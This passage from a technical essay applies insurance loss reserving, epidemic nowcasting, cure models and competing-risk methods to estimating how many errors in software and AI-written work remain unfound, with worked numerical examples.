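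The estimate has stayed at $100 billion since then. AM Best's *Best's Special Report*, based on data to the end of 2024, again puts the amount insurers have not yet provided for at about $3 billion. Insurers added $1.5 billion in asbestos losses in 2024, the most in five years, so two more years like that would use up the remainder.

Estimates can also be too high after a surge in reporting. The American Academy of Actuaries (2002) found that asbestos litigation was accelerating when most people had expected it to decline, and cited estimates of $200 billion to $275 billion for its total cost. But by 2007, annual filings at four large asbestos trusts had fallen to between a sixth and a twelfth of their 2002 level (Mealey's Litigation Report, 2008). A forecast that assumed the earlier filing rate would continue would have been far too high. Like a team that adopts a new scanning tool, the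 forecasters could not tell how much of the surge came from claims being filed sooner than they otherwise would have been.

### How errors differ from insurance claims

Someone who has been in a car accident usually knows about it and wants to be paid. Most claims therefore arrive without the insurer looking for them, and their delays are stable enough for growth factors to be useful. An error, by contrast, may harm nobody who would recognize it, and nobody may be looking for it. The 25-year-old flaw in curl was found during an intense period of AI-assisted searching, not because it had reached a particular age.

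The growth factors in a triangle of errors therefore depend on how hard people looked in the past as well as how hard the errors were to find. If a team moves its reviewers from old code to new features, it will find fewer errors in the old code, and the factors will fall. The chain-ladder estimate of hidden errors would then fall too, but only because the team had stopped looking. Epidemiologists have models in which delays change over time, but a triangle alone is not enough to distinguish a change in detection from a change in the error rate.

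Insurers can also check their factors against old years in which they have settled every claim. Hardy's examples assume that the oldest year is one of these. There is no equivalent point at which all of a quarter's errors are known to have been found. If nobody has found an error in a piece of work for two years, the work may be sound, or nobody may have examined it.

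## How does epidemic nowcasting handle delays that change?

Nowcasting uses the reports received so far to estimate how many events have already happened. Health agencies use it during outbreaks because recent days look quieter than they were until the late reports arrive. The early methods came from insurance. One of them, the chain ladder, relies on a stable pattern of reporting delays, but in an outbreak that pattern can change within days.

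Reporting delays shortened during a large outbreak of *E. coli* in Germany in 2011. In *Bayesian Nowcasting during the STEC O104:H4 Outbreak in Germany, 2011*, Höhle and an der Heiden studied reports of its most serious complication, haemolytic uremic syndrome. On 23 May, local and state health authorities were asked to pass on suspected cases directly, without the usual quality checks. A method still based on the older, longer delays would have overestimated the number of patients because reports were arriving faster.

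### The standard model

Lison, Abbott and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Bayesian modeling to nowcast the effective reproduction number*, set out a typical model, restated here for errors instead of infections. Let *Nₜₖ* be the number of errors that a team made in month *t* and found *k* months later. These are the cells of a delay triangle before anyone adds them up. The model treats each cell as a random count:

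*Nₜₖ* ~ Poisson(*λₜ* × *pₜₖ*),

where *λₜ* is the expected number of errors made in month *t*, and *pₜₖ* is the probability that the team finds such an error after *k* months.

The expected number of errors follows a random walk, so it drifts from month to month:

log *λₜ* ~ Normal(log *λₜ₋₁*, *σ²*).

Each month's level is centred on the previous month's, and the data determine the typical step size, *σ*. If a month has few finds so far, its estimate depends more on the months before.

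The delay probabilities come from hazards. If *hₜₖ* is the hazard at age *k* for errors made in month *t*, then

*pₜₖ* = *hₜₖ* × (1 − *hₜ₀*) × (1 − *hₜ₁*) × … × (1 − *hₜ,ₖ₋₁*).

The hazards do not have to stay the same. Their log-odds are a sum of three terms:

log(*hₜₖ* / (1 − *hₜₖ*)) = usual level at age *k* + origin effect for month *t* + calendar effect for month *t* + *k*.

The origin effect covers changes in the work itself, such as a switch to an AI tool that makes subtler errors. The calendar effect covers changes that affect work of every age at the same time, such as reviewers being on holiday for a month. A calendar effect that halves the odds of detection lowers a hazard of 0.40 to 0.25 and a hazard of 0.25 to 0.14.

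To fit the model, software draws many sets of values for *λ* and *p* that are compatible with the finds so far and the analyst's prior assumptions. For each set, it draws a random count for every empty cell of the triangle and adds these counts to the recorded finds. The spread of the resulting totals gives a prediction interval that allows for both chance and uncertainty about the delays.

The calendar effect is the main advantage over a fixed delay pattern. In the insurance-style example, reviewers found half the usual number of errors in the latest quarter, whatever the age of the work. At the earlier pace, they would have found 80 errors in the third quarter's work and 30 in the second's, but they found 40 and 15. The chain ladder calculates its growth factors from these low figures and projects about 270 errors for the newest quarter. A model with a calendar effect can attribute the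 shortfall to the date. It then counts the newest quarter's 160 finds as 320 at the normal pace, and its estimate returns to about 672.

This works because the slowdown also affected older work. If it affects only the newest work, it appears in no other row of the triangle, and the result depends on whether the priors let *λ* or the hazards change more easily.

A new scanning tool is harder to model. The standard calendar effect shifts the odds equally at every age, but the tool in the earlier example made hard errors ten times easier to find and left easy ones unchanged. The errors still unfound in old work are mostly hard ones, so the hazard would rise sharply for old work but barely change for new work. The analyst would have to let the calendar effect vary with age, which takes more data to estimate.

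### From fixed delays to changing ones

Höhle and an der Heiden describe Lawless's 1994 method, which estimates the delay pattern with the reverse-time hazard and divides the reports received so far for each day by the share expected to have arrived. If a day has no reports yet, its estimate is zero, however recent the day is. Höhle and an der Heiden built a Bayesian version, then extended it with a smooth epidemic curve and delays that could change on a given date, such as 23 May.

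*Nowcasting by Bayesian Smoothing* (McGough, Johansson and colleagues, 2020) added the random walk and compared the two approaches on dengue in Puerto Rico. Only about 4% of dengue cases were on record in the week when symptoms began, so many weeks started with no reports. The earlier method, run with fixed delays, produced a nowcast in only 55% of weeks, while the random-walk model produced one every week. In the weeks when both methods produced a nowcast, the relative error was 0.46 for the random-walk model and 1.24 for the earlier method. The random-walk model's 95% intervals contained the true count 85% of the time, compared with 90% for the earlier method.

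The random-walk model assumes one delay pattern for all the recent data it uses. It handles changing delays only indirectly, by keeping each estimate close to the recent level of cases. McGough and colleagues tested this on influenza data that they altered to make reporting speed up in busy weeks. The model's relative error rose from 0.07 to 0.30, while the earlier method's rose to 0.62.

Smoothing did not prevent every false alarm. In one week of August 1998, first-week dengue reports rose by 16, after typically changing by two or three a week over the previous ten weeks, and the model greatly overestimated the number of cases. The estimate was corrected a week later. A team whose errors take months to find would wait much longer for the correction.

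Using only the latest data lets a model follow a change in delays sooner, but makes its estimates less stable. With a 5-week window, the relative error for dengue was 7.4, compared with 0.60 for a 104-week window. Windows of 12 weeks or more did about equally well.

Later models let the delays vary. *Nowcasting the COVID‐19 pandemic in Bavaria* (Günther, Bender and colleagues, 2020) allowed them to change over time and by weekday, and Lison and colleagues included both origin and calendar effects. They also found that smoothing case counts in a separate step can bias nowcasts while an epidemic is growing or shrinking exponentially. Their random walk predicts that next month will be like this month, which is a poor assumption for work that doubles every six months. A team could correct for this by setting *λₜ* to the number of work items finished that month times an error rate, and letting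 only the error rate drift.

### Testing nowcasts by replay

An analyst can test a nowcasting method by making a nowcast from only the data available on some earlier date, then comparing it with what people later reported. Repeating this for many dates shows how large the errors usually are and how often the intervals contain the true value.

In *Collaborative nowcasting of COVID-19 hospitalization incidences in Germany*, Wolffram, Abbott and colleagues (2023) ran a stricter, real-time test. They registered their evaluation plan in advance and collected nowcasts from eight models every day from 22 November 2021 to 29 April 2022. Each nowcast covered the day it was made and the 28 days before. They compared the nowcasts with the data as they stood on 8 August 2022.

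They used the weighted interval score, which combines the error of the central estimate with scores for several prediction intervals. An interval's score is its width, plus a penalty if the true value falls outside it. For a 95% interval, the penalty is 40 times the distance from the true value to the nearest end of the interval. A 95% interval from 600 to 750 therefore scores 150 if the true value is 700, but 550 if it is 760. Lower scores are better, so the score penalizes both very wide intervals and narrow ones that miss the true value.

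Most models scored roughly 80% lower than the uncorrected data, where lower is better, and the best national model scored about 90% lower. However, nearly all the models' intervals were too narrow, and for days four weeks in the past, some models' intervals contained only a few of the true values. The two best-calibrated models based their intervals on the size of their own past errors rather than on a formula for random variation.

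#### What happened when delays shifted

In mid-November 2021, COVID-19 overwhelmed hospitals in Saxony and reporting slowed abruptly. Most models produced nowcasts that were too low because they treated the drop in reports as a drop in patients. This case is the closest parallel to reviewers who cannot keep up with AI-written work, and the error made the problem look smaller than it was. The organizers knew about the disruption and posted a warning on their website.

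Reporting also fell over the Easter weekend of 2022, and the combined national nowcast for the following Tuesday was considerably too low. One model, which allowed delays to change over time, then gave an extremely wide interval for Lower Saxony, probably because its calculations had become unstable.

The best national model failed in a different way, by producing nowcasts that were too high when the milder Omicron variant arrived. It predicted hospitalizations from the number of positive tests, and a smaller share of positive tests now led to hospitalization. A team that predicts errors from the number of finished work items can go wrong in the same way if its error rate has changed since last year.

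*An application of nowcasting methods* (Mellor, Tang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar weakness in weekly replays of norovirus cases in England during the winter of 2023 to 2024. Two of the models in the table correct the latest week's incomplete reports, while the other two ignore them and extrapolate from earlier weeks.

| Method | Uses the latest incomplete reports | Mean daily score | Truth inside 50% interval | Truth inside 90% interval |
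|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat last week's counts | no | 7.73 | 7% | 7% |
| Forecast from the trend | no | 4.57 | 53% | 90% |
| Bayesian delay model | yes | 3.03 | 64% | 88% |
| Smooth-curve delay model | yes | 2.29 | 57% | 89% |

The delay models did best overall. But in the week ending 14 January 2024, unusually few early reports came in, and both delay models underestimated the number of cases. The trend forecast did not underestimate them because it did not use those reports, so it would also miss a real fall in cases that began that week. Comparing the two kinds of estimate is a useful check for a team, since a gap between them means that either the number of errors or the speed of detection has changed.

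The most practical remedy is to know when the reporting process changes. McGough and colleagues note that modellers rarely know this in real time. But *Nowcasting the 2022 mpox outbreak in England* credits its success to modellers working inside the teams that collected and processed the data, where they could add each change to the model as it happened. A software team should be able to do the same, because it knows when it adopted a scanner, hired an auditor or moved its reviewers to other work.

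### Replaying an error log

A replay needs the error log exactly as it was on each past date. Filtering today's log by discovery date is not enough, because people later merge duplicate entries, withdraw false reports and revise the recorded dates on which errors were made.

In January 2022 the German state of Bremen removed some hospitalizations from its records, presumably because the original reports were wrong. Nowcasts from the days before had included them and were too high. A replay built from the corrected records would leave out those entries and make the method look better than it was.

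Johnson, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Baseline nowcasting methods for handling delays in epidemiological data*, replayed the German data with a version of the chain ladder. They used the final version of the cleaned data throughout because nobody had systematically archived the daily versions. Their 50% intervals contained the later count 55% of the time, and their 95% intervals contained it 96% of the time. These intervals were much better calibrated than those of most models in the original trial, but the data were cleaner and the target was easier because it included only reports that arrived within 40 days.

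Johnson and colleagues also found a bug that affected how one of the original eight models calculated uncertainty. Fixing it improved the model's national score by about 12%. The code had run daily through the winter of 2021 to 2022 and had been part of a published comparison, but nobody found the bug until someone rebuilt the method and got different results.

A team can avoid the archiving problem with little effort by saving a dated copy of its error log every week. It should also save the number of finished work items and the dates of any changes in how it looks for errors.

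Even with perfect snapshots, a replay can only compare a nowcast with the errors found later. If a model predicts that the team will find 100 more errors and the team does, the model will score well even if another 300 remain hidden.

### The choice of maximum delay

Nowcasting models usually set a maximum delay and fix the hazard at 1 when an error reaches that age, which assumes that every error is found by then. This assumption can be almost true for infectious diseases. McGough and colleagues set the maximum for dengue at 10 weeks, after more than 99% of the cases in their first two years of data had been reported within that time.

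The choice of maximum delay still caused problems in Germany. About 85% of hospitalizations were on record after 14 days, but more than 3% were still missing after 70 days. Most teams set a maximum of around 40 days, which biased their nowcasts downwards. When one team reran its model with a maximum of 80 days, its scores improved. The evaluation had the same problem, because reports kept arriving after the date Wolffram and colleagues had chosen for the final data. They concluded that predicting only the reports that arrive within a fixed time might have been better.

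For errors in work, the maximum delay can determine the estimate. In the table's hypothetical example, a team made 1,000 errors a year ago and has found 830 of them. Delays follow the earlier long-tailed pattern, in which 80% of errors have a mean latency of 3 months and 20% have a mean latency of 48 months. The team's model estimates this pattern perfectly up to the maximum delay.

| Maximum delay | Estimated mean latency (months) | Estimated number still hidden |
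|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.9 | 0 |
| 2 years | 3.7 | 49 |
| 4 years | 5.3 | 97 |
| 10 years | 9.4 | 154 |
| No maximum (the truth) | 12.0 | 170 |

An analyst who scored each model only on errors found within that model's maximum delay would not see the problem in a replay, because every row of the table would pass.

Lison and colleagues suggest that the 95th percentile of the observed delays can inform the choice, but say it should ultimately rest on knowledge of the reporting system. The percentile alone would be badly misleading when the amount of work is growing fast. If the hazard is constant, the true mean latency is 24 months and the amount of work doubles every 6 months, then 95% of the errors found so far have a latency below about 19 months, but only 55% of all errors do.

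Li and White (2021), in *Bayesian back-calculation and nowcasting for line list data during the COVID-19 pandemic*, report that their method is robust to a wrong maximum delay and to changes in the delay pattern. This is encouraging for diseases, where a reasonable maximum delay misses few cases, but it is weak evidence that the method would work for errors, because the maximum could miss a large share of them.

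A longer maximum delay also requires a longer record. By default, Johnson and colleagues' software uses data covering three times the maximum delay, partly to estimate the delays and partly to measure past mistakes. That is 120 days for a 40-day maximum and 15 years for a 5-year maximum. Linux developers have not been using the "Fixes:" tag in its present form for 15 years, and even a 5-year maximum would be too short for many of the Linux bugs in Qu's data.

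The number of maximum-delay periods the records span matters as much as the number of errors. The dengue test covered 989 weeks, nearly a hundred times its maximum delay, so it included many changes in reporting. Suppose a team has three years of monthly records and sets a maximum delay of 12 months. It needs the first year or so to observe one complete cohort, and the last year to get the final count for the newest cohort it scores. That leaves about 12 monthly replays, which overlap so much that they amount to little more than one independent test.

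For AI-written work, a nowcast is therefore most useful for a limited question, such as how many errors the team will have found within six months of finishing the work. The team can check the answer fairly soon and watch whether it changes. The nowcast does not estimate the total number of errors in the work.

### Noticing, recording and tracing

A reporting delay is often several delays in a row. In the German E. coli outbreak of 2011, news of a patient passed from the hospital to the local health department, then to the state, then to the Robert Koch Institute. Altmann, Wadl and colleagues (2011), in *Timeliness of Surveillance during Outbreak of Shiga Toxin–producing Escherichia coli Infection*, found that reports moved faster than the law required but that every level could still improve. The COVID-19 hospital figures counted patients by the date of their positive test, so the delay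 included both the time until the patient went to hospital and the time until the hospital reported the admission.

An error is similarly noticed, recorded and then traced, and it usually enters a latency dataset only after it has been traced. An analyst who models these steps as one delay can mistake a paperwork backlog for a failure to detect errors.

Suppose a team notices 100 errors a month and takes an average of 1 month to trace each one, with a constant hazard. Then the engineers who trace them get busier, and the average rises to 3 months. The number of errors traced per month immediately drops from 100 to 33, then recovers to about 75 after three months as the queue grows. Someone who counted only traced errors would think detection had fallen sharply, even though the team still notices 100 errors a month.

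If each step has its own date, the analyst can model each delay separately. Recording and tracing usually take days or weeks, so even a new team has seen many errors go through both steps, and nowcasting should work about as well as it does for diseases. This gives a good estimate of how many errors people noticed each month, including those not yet recorded or traced. The time from making an error to noticing it is still hard to estimate, but changes in recording and tracing no longer distort the estimate.

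Some errors never get an origin date. Lison and colleagues have the same problem with patients whose first day of symptoms is unknown. They advise against excluding these patients, because the share with missing dates can change over time. Their model counts these patients by report date and uses other patients' delays to estimate when their symptoms began. The same approach could apply to an error log, but the simulations that support it removed dates at random. If the origins of old errors are harder to trace, the estimated detection times will still be too short.

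## What if some errors will never be found?

The methods so far count only errors that somebody eventually finds. An insurer's tail factor allows for late finds, and a nowcasting model assumes that every error is found by the maximum delay. But some errors may never be found. A bug may cause trouble only under conditions that never arise, and a wrong figure may sit in a report that nobody opens again. The never-found share is the fraction of all errors that are never found.

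Cancer statisticians have a similar problem, because a patient who is well may be cured or may relapse later. Boag proposed the first model for this in 1949, using data on 121 women with breast cancer. He assumed that treatment had cured some of them and that the survival times of the rest followed a lognormal curve, which has a long tail. According to *Mixture cure model methodology in survival analysis* (Maller, Resnick and colleagues, 2024), an exponential curve fitted the data slightly better, but Boag preferred the lognormal because it also suited other cancers he had studied. Berkson and Gage (1952), in *Survival Curve for Cancer Patients Following Treatment*, derived a simpler curve with two parameters. It fitted data on breast and stomach cancer well, apart from systematic deviations that differed between data sets.

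### The mixture cure model

Let *π* be the never-found share and S₀(*t*) the survival function of the errors that somebody will eventually find. The survival function of all errors is then

S(*t*) = *π* + (1 − *π*) S₀(*t*).

S₀ falls to zero, so the whole curve levels off at *π*. Statisticians call this a mixture cure model. The flat end of the curve, which represents cured patients in medicine, here represents errors that nobody will ever correct.

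To fit the model, an analyst needs a cohort of errors known to exist, such as planted ones. Sy and Taylor (2000), in *Estimation in a Cox Proportional Hazards Cure Model*, give the factor that each case contributes to the likelihood:

- An error found at age *t* contributes (1 − *π*) *f*₀(*t*), where *f*₀ is the probability density that goes with S₀.
- An error still unfound after follow-up *u* contributes *π* + (1 − *π*) S₀(*u*).

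As Amico and Van Keilegom point out, an error that has not been found may be findable or may never be found, so its factor includes both possibilities. The probability that such an error will never be found is *π*/S(*u*). If the never-found share is 40% and the other errors have a constant hazard and a mean latency of 6 months, this probability is 40% on the day the error is made, 64% after 6 months, 83% after a year and 97% after two years.

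Sy and Taylor's method uses these probabilities as weights, counting each unfound error as partly in one group and partly in the other. It estimates *π* and S₀, recalculates the weights, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

A register of found errors cannot be used to estimate *π*, the share of errors that will never be found. Each error in the register contributes (1 − *π*) *f*₀(*x*), and the truncation-adjusted likelihood divides this by (1 − *π*) *F*₀(*t*), where *F*₀ = 1 − S₀, so the factor (1 − *π*) cancels.

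### Separating the share from the timing

Some kinds of error may be more likely than others to stay hidden for good, and some may just take longer to find. Farewell's 1982 version of the model, which Sy and Taylor describe, allows for both. It uses a logistic regression for the share and a separate regression for the timing. Let *x* be 1 for errors that produce a wrong number and 0 for errors that crash the program. A common form of the model is

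log(*π* / (1 − *π*)) = *a* + *bx*

hazard of findable errors = *h*₀(*t*) × exp(*cx*).

The coefficient *b* changes the level at which the curve flattens, and *c* changes how fast it gets there.

Suppose 20% of crash errors will never be found, and the rest have a mean latency of 6 months. After 6 months, a team has found 51% of its crash errors but only 38% of its wrong-number errors. Perhaps 40% of the wrong-number errors will never be found, and the rest have the same 6-month mean latency. Or perhaps only 20% will never be found, and the rest have a mean latency of 9.3 months. Throughout the first 6 months, the percentage of wrong-number errors found would differ by less than two points between these explanations, but after five years it would be 60% under the first and 80% under the second.

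Putter and Andersen (2026), in *No cure for cure models*, argue that a wrong assumption about timing can reverse the estimated effect on the share of patients cured. In one of their simulations, one group of patients had half the other group's odds of being cured, but standard software estimated twice the odds. The software assumed that the hazards of uncured patients in the two groups kept a constant ratio, but in the simulated data the ratio changed over time.

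This result depends on who counts as cured. In the first group, the hazard of the supposedly uncured patients falls so quickly that half of them never have the event. If that half counts as cured, two-thirds of the first group are cured, compared with half of the other group, and the software's result was right. The same ambiguity applies to errors. The flat part of the curve includes both errors that no reviewer could recognize and errors that a reviewer would recognize if anyone were still looking.

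### Sound work looks like work with hidden errors

Most teams don't have a complete list of their errors, so they would have to fit the model to work items instead. The flat end of the curve would then include both items without errors and items whose errors nobody will find.

Suppose a fraction *q* of items contain one error each and the rest are sound. The probability that an item has no known error at age *t* is

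1 − *q*(1 − *π*) + *q*(1 − *π*) S₀(*t*).

The curve depends on the faulty share and the never-found share only through the product *q*(1 − *π*), so it cannot be used to estimate them separately. In the table, a team has finished 1,000 items, and its curve levels off with 94% of them apparently free of errors.

| Faulty items | Never-found share | Errors eventually found | Errors hidden for good |
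|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0% | 60 | 0 |
| 100 | 40% | 60 | 40 |
| 300 | 80% | 60 | 240 |

If the findable errors turn up at the same speed in all three rows, the rows produce the same curve at every age, so neither a longer wait nor a larger sample would distinguish them. A cure model fitted to such data will give a "cured" share of 94%, which is easy to misread as the share of sound work.

Karakatsoulis (2024), in *A Generalized Mixture Cure Model Incorporating Known Cured Individuals*, extends the model to cases where some cured people can be identified, and finds that using this information makes the estimates more precise. The equivalent for work would be an item that somebody has proved correct. The unproved items would still be a mixture of sound and flawed ones, and they may be more complicated than the proved ones.

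### Two models that agree for a year

Even with a complete list of errors, it can be impossible to tell a never-found share from a long tail. Consider two models of the same team:

- **Model A:** 40% of errors are never found, and the rest have a constant hazard and a mean latency of 6 months. S(*t*) = 0.4 + 0.6 exp(−*t*/6).
- **Model B:** every error is found eventually, but some take extremely long. S(*t*) = (1 + *t*/4.57)^(−0.568).

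Model B results if each error has its own constant hazard and these hazards follow a particular gamma distribution. None of the hazards is zero, but about 17% of errors have a hazard so low that each would take more than ten years to find on average.

| Months since the errors were made | Found, Model A | Found, Model B | Mean latency of those found, Model A (months) | Mean latency of those found, Model B (months) |
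|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17.0% | 18.6% | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 6 | 37.9% | 37.9% | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| 12 | 51.9% | 51.9% | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| 24 | 58.9% | 64.7% | 5.6 | 6.6 |
| 60 | 60.0% | 77.8% | 6.0 | 12.0 |
| 120 | 60.0% | 84.7% | 6.0 | 17.9 |

During the first year the curves are never more than about 1.6 percentage points apart. If an analyst followed 200 known errors for that year, the data would typically be only about 1.6 times as probable under the true model as under the other. Maller and colleagues call this problem "near non-identifiability". A family of curves that included both models would fit almost equally well with a never-found share of 0% or 40%.

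A second year of follow-up would make it much easier to tell the two models apart. Of 1,000 errors, the team would find about 70 in the second year under Model A and about 128 under Model B. After 18 months, the share still unfound under Model B drops below 40%, which is impossible under Model A.

The mean latency is a poor summary under either model. Under Model B, it is infinite because the tail falls too slowly, and the mean for found errors keeps rising as records get longer. Under Model A, the mean is 6 months for errors that are eventually found, but it is undefined or infinite once errors that are never found are included.

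The median is much safer. It is 10.8 months under Model A and 10.9 under Model B, so an analyst can report it without choosing between them. If the team has not yet found half of the errors, the analyst can report the share found by a fixed age, such as 6 months. Putter and Andersen similarly advise medical researchers to model how many events have happened by each date and avoid estimates "at infinity".

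### Testing whether follow-up is long enough

A long flat stretch at the end of a survival curve suggests that few findable errors are left. Boag's curve was flat after about 90 months, except for one death at 120.6 months. Its final height gives an estimated cured share of 30%, with a 95% interval from 19% to 48%.

In 1992, Maller and Zhou proposed a formal condition under which follow-up is sufficient if the longest follow-up is at least as long as the longest possible latency of a findable error. If the longest follow-up is shorter, the end of the curve is too high, which overstates the never-found share in a cohort of known errors and makes the work look sounder than it is when the cohort consists of work items.

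Their test measures the gap between the last find and the end of the longest follow-up, then counts the finds in a window of the same length just before the last find. If follow-up ended too soon, finds should continue almost to the end, so the gap will be short and the window will contain few finds. Maller and colleagues show that in that case, the probability of *k* or more finds in the window is about (3/4)^*k* in large samples. Ten or more finds are therefore evidence, at roughly the 5% level, that follow-up was sufficient.

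*A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness* (Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to 261 leukaemia patients. The last relapse, death or treatment failure came at 4.60 years, and the longest follow-up was 7.28 years. The window, from 1.9 to 4.6 years, contained 19 of these events, so the follow-up passed.

The 3/4 rule assumes that lengths of follow-up are spread smoothly up to the longest. When the amount of work grows over time, few errors have follow-up close to the longest. For example, if work doubles every 6 months, only one-fifteenth of the errors in a two-year record come from the first 6 months.

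#### How the tests fail

*Testing for sufficient follow-up in censored survival data by using extremes* (Xie, Escobar-Bach and Van Keilegom, 2023) reports simulations in which a version of Maller and Zhou's test wrongly indicated that follow-up was sufficient more often than its stated error rate. The problem got worse as follow-up became longer.

In a more basic example, Putter and Andersen simulated 5,000 people whose hazard rose and fell in waves, and ended follow-up during a lull. Nobody was cured, but Maller and Zhou's tests indicated both a cured group and sufficient follow-up, and the fitted model put the cured share at about 55%. When Putter and Andersen extended follow-up to the next lull, the tests gave the same results, and the estimate fell to 25%. Discovery of errors could easily come in waves like this if a team audits once a year or a better tool appears after a quiet period.

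A change in how people look for events can also affect whether the data support a cure model. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues studied 48 transplant patients in a trial that monitored them actively for one year and passively after that. The full data, which covered up to 1.6 years, gave little support for a cure model, but the data from the first year alone supported one. A team's data on code errors has the same kind of change if the team reviews new code closely and later relies on users' complaints.

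#### Newer tests

Xie and colleagues start from the opposite assumption, that follow-up is sufficient, and test it by comparing the height of the curve's flat end with an estimate that extrapolates beyond the data. The extrapolation assumes a light tail, as in the Weibull and lognormal curves, but Model B's tail is too heavy. The test can also miss follow-up that is too short. In one simulated setting where 30% of cases were cured, it detected the problem only 13% of the time with 400 cases, but 94% of the time with 1,800.

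Yuen and Musta (2024), in *Testing for sufficient follow-up in survival data with a cure fraction*, consider it safer to assume that follow-up is insufficient until there is strong evidence otherwise. They also relax the condition, because it is unrealistic to assume a strict latest possible date for an event. Follow-up is "practically" sufficient if, say, fewer than 1% of the events that will ever happen are still to come. Model A meets this standard after 28 months, and Model B after about 1,260 years.

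Their test assumes that events become steadily rarer towards the end of the data. That assumption could fail if a new scanning tool turned up many old errors at once. The analyst must also choose an age after which an event is almost impossible. For curl, which had a 25-year-old flaw, that age would have to be more than 25 years. *Testing for sufficient follow-up in cure models with categorical covariates* (Yuen, Musta and Van Keilegom, 2025) extends the test to data with several groups, because requiring each group to pass separately is too strict and often fails to detect sufficient follow-up.

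Silva-Resende, Alvares and colleagues (2026), in *A parametric framework for assessing and estimating sufficient follow-up time*, also calculate how much more follow-up a study needs. They fit a cure model and compare its cured share with the height at which the observed curve ends. If an analyst fitted Model A after 12 months, the curve would end at 48% and the model's cured share would be 40%, so the follow-up would look too short. The model would predict that the curve needs another 12.6 months to come within one percentage point of 40%. But if Model B were true, only 35% of errors would be unfound by then, and that share would still be falling. The calculation therefore depends on fitting the right model, though in this case the extra follow-up would reveal the mistake.

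### Reasons to expect errors that nobody will find

We can rarely tell from the data alone whether some errors will never be found. Farewell (1986), in *Mixture models in survival analysis*, examined the risks of cure models and recommended looking at the whole likelihood function, which shows how many different values for the cured share fit the data. Sy and Taylor cite Farewell's warning against using these models indiscriminately and ask for good biological as well as empirical evidence of a cured group. For example, radiation can kill every cell of a tumour, which is a reason to expect that some patients will never relapse.

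Sy and Taylor's own method depends on this evidence. To stabilize the estimates, they treat everyone who is still well after the last observed relapse as cured. This is reasonable if doctors know that relapses happen within a certain period. For errors, it would mean assuming that any error still hidden after the latest find will never be found.

Maller and colleagues are less worried, arguing that allowing for a cured group when there is none does little or no harm, apart from some bias in small samples. That may be true when follow-up is long. But with only a year of data from Model B, an analyst could fit Model A and conclude that 40% of errors would never be found, when continued searching would find them all.

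For errors in work, there are several plausible reasons to expect a never-found group:

- The error has no visible effect. The faulty code may never run, or it may handle a case that never occurs.
- Nobody uses the work again. A report may inform one decision and then stay in an archive.
- Nothing remains to check the work against. If a team has deleted the raw data behind a figure, even a careful reader may be unable to tell that the figure is wrong.
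- The checks share the author's mistake. If an AI system misunderstands a requirement and then writes both the program and its tests, the tests will pass. A reviewer who relies on those tests will not find the error either.

Errors that disappear when someone replaces the work are a separate case, because they might otherwise have been found.

These reasons apply to particular kinds of error, so a team can check directly whether they hold. It can measure how much of its code never runs, or count the reports that nobody has opened in a year. Such figures help the team judge whether a never-found share of 40% is believable, though they do not give the share itself.

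The reasons an error would never be found can also stop applying. A bug in code that never runs may become harmful when a new feature starts to use that code, and a better detector may recognize errors that earlier reviewers could not. An analyst who estimated curl's never-found share in 2025 might well have included the 25-year-old flaw that was found a year later. A never-found share estimated from past data therefore depends on the methods people used to look for errors at the time.

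## What if work is replaced before its errors are found?

When a team deletes or rewrites work, it usually loses the chance to find the errors in the old version. Such changes are common in software. *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (Gurov, 2026) traced 32.5 million lines through the histories of 120 projects. In a sample of about two million lines, developers had removed a quarter along with their file or in a large edit, and had deleted or rewritten another fifth in small edits. Only 46% were unchanged when observation ended.

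Replacement is a competing event. An analyst who treats it like the end of the study can misjudge both how quickly people find errors and how many they find.

### When it is harmless to lose an item

Putter, Fiocco and Geskus (2007), in *Tutorial in biostatistics*, list three reasons why a case stops being observed: the study ends, the person leaves it, or another event makes the event of interest impossible. The end of the study is usually harmless, because its date has nothing to do with how ill a patient is. The other two reasons may be related to the outcome, which statisticians call informative censoring. The Kaplan–Meier method assumes that there is no such relation.

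The direction of the bias depends on who leaves. Putter and colleagues explain that the survival curve is too high if the sickest patients leave a study, and too low if healthy patients leave because they see no need for check-ups.

Replacing work before its errors are found can make latency look too long or too short. A programmer who finds a function suspicious may rewrite it without filing a bug report. Somebody would probably have found its errors soon, so the data are missing some quick finds and latency looks too long. The same happens when a company withdraws a product that keeps failing. The opposite happens when a team archives a report that nobody reads. Its errors would have taken years to find, so treating them as ordinary censored cases makes latency look too short.

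### How hard people look and how much they find

When replacement is a competing event, the hazard and the share of errors found measure different things. The cause-specific hazard of detection is the rate at which people find errors of a given age, relative to the number still unfound in work that is still in place, so it shows how hard people are looking. The cumulative incidence is the share of all errors, including those in replaced work, that people have found by a given age.

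If *h*(*s*) is the cause-specific hazard and S(*s*) is now the probability that an error of age *s* has been neither found nor replaced, the cumulative incidence is

*F*₁(*t*) = ∫ *h*(*s*) S(*s*) d*s*, taken from 0 to *t*.

The standard estimator, Aalen–Johansen, adds this up from the data. Suppose an auditor planted 100 errors three quarters ago and another 100 one quarter ago, and has watched all of them since.

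| Quarter of age | At risk at start | Found | Replaced | Hazard of detection | Share neither found nor replaced at start | Share of all errors found in quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 40 | 60 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 50 | 10 | 15 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 25 | 5 | 5 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

The last column is the product of the two before it, and its entries add up to a 35% cumulative incidence of discovery after three quarters. The same calculation for replacement gives 50%, and the remaining 15% of errors are still in place and unfound. The number at risk drops from 100 to 50 after the first quarter because observation of the newer errors ends. This censoring is harmless, and the estimator allows for it.

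A Kaplan–Meier estimate that treats replacement as censoring puts the share of errors found at 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. Reversing the roles puts the share replaced at 61%, which makes an impossible total of 110%. Putter and colleagues found the same problem in data on 329 men with HIV, where the competing events were AIDS and the appearance of a more dangerous form of the virus. After 13 years, the Kaplan–Meier estimates were 57% and 50%, while the cumulative incidences were 41% and 38%.

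#### Constant rates

If people find errors at a constant 5% a month and teams replace work at a constant monthly rate *c*, the share of errors ever found is 0.05/(0.05 + *c*), and the mean latency of the found errors is 1/(0.05 + *c*) months.

| Replacement per month | Ever found | Mean latency of finds (months) | Found within 12 months | Kaplan–Meier estimate for 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
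| 0% | 100% | 20 | 45% | 45% |
| 5% | 50% | 10 | 35% | 45% |
| 15% | 25% | 5 | 23% | 45% |

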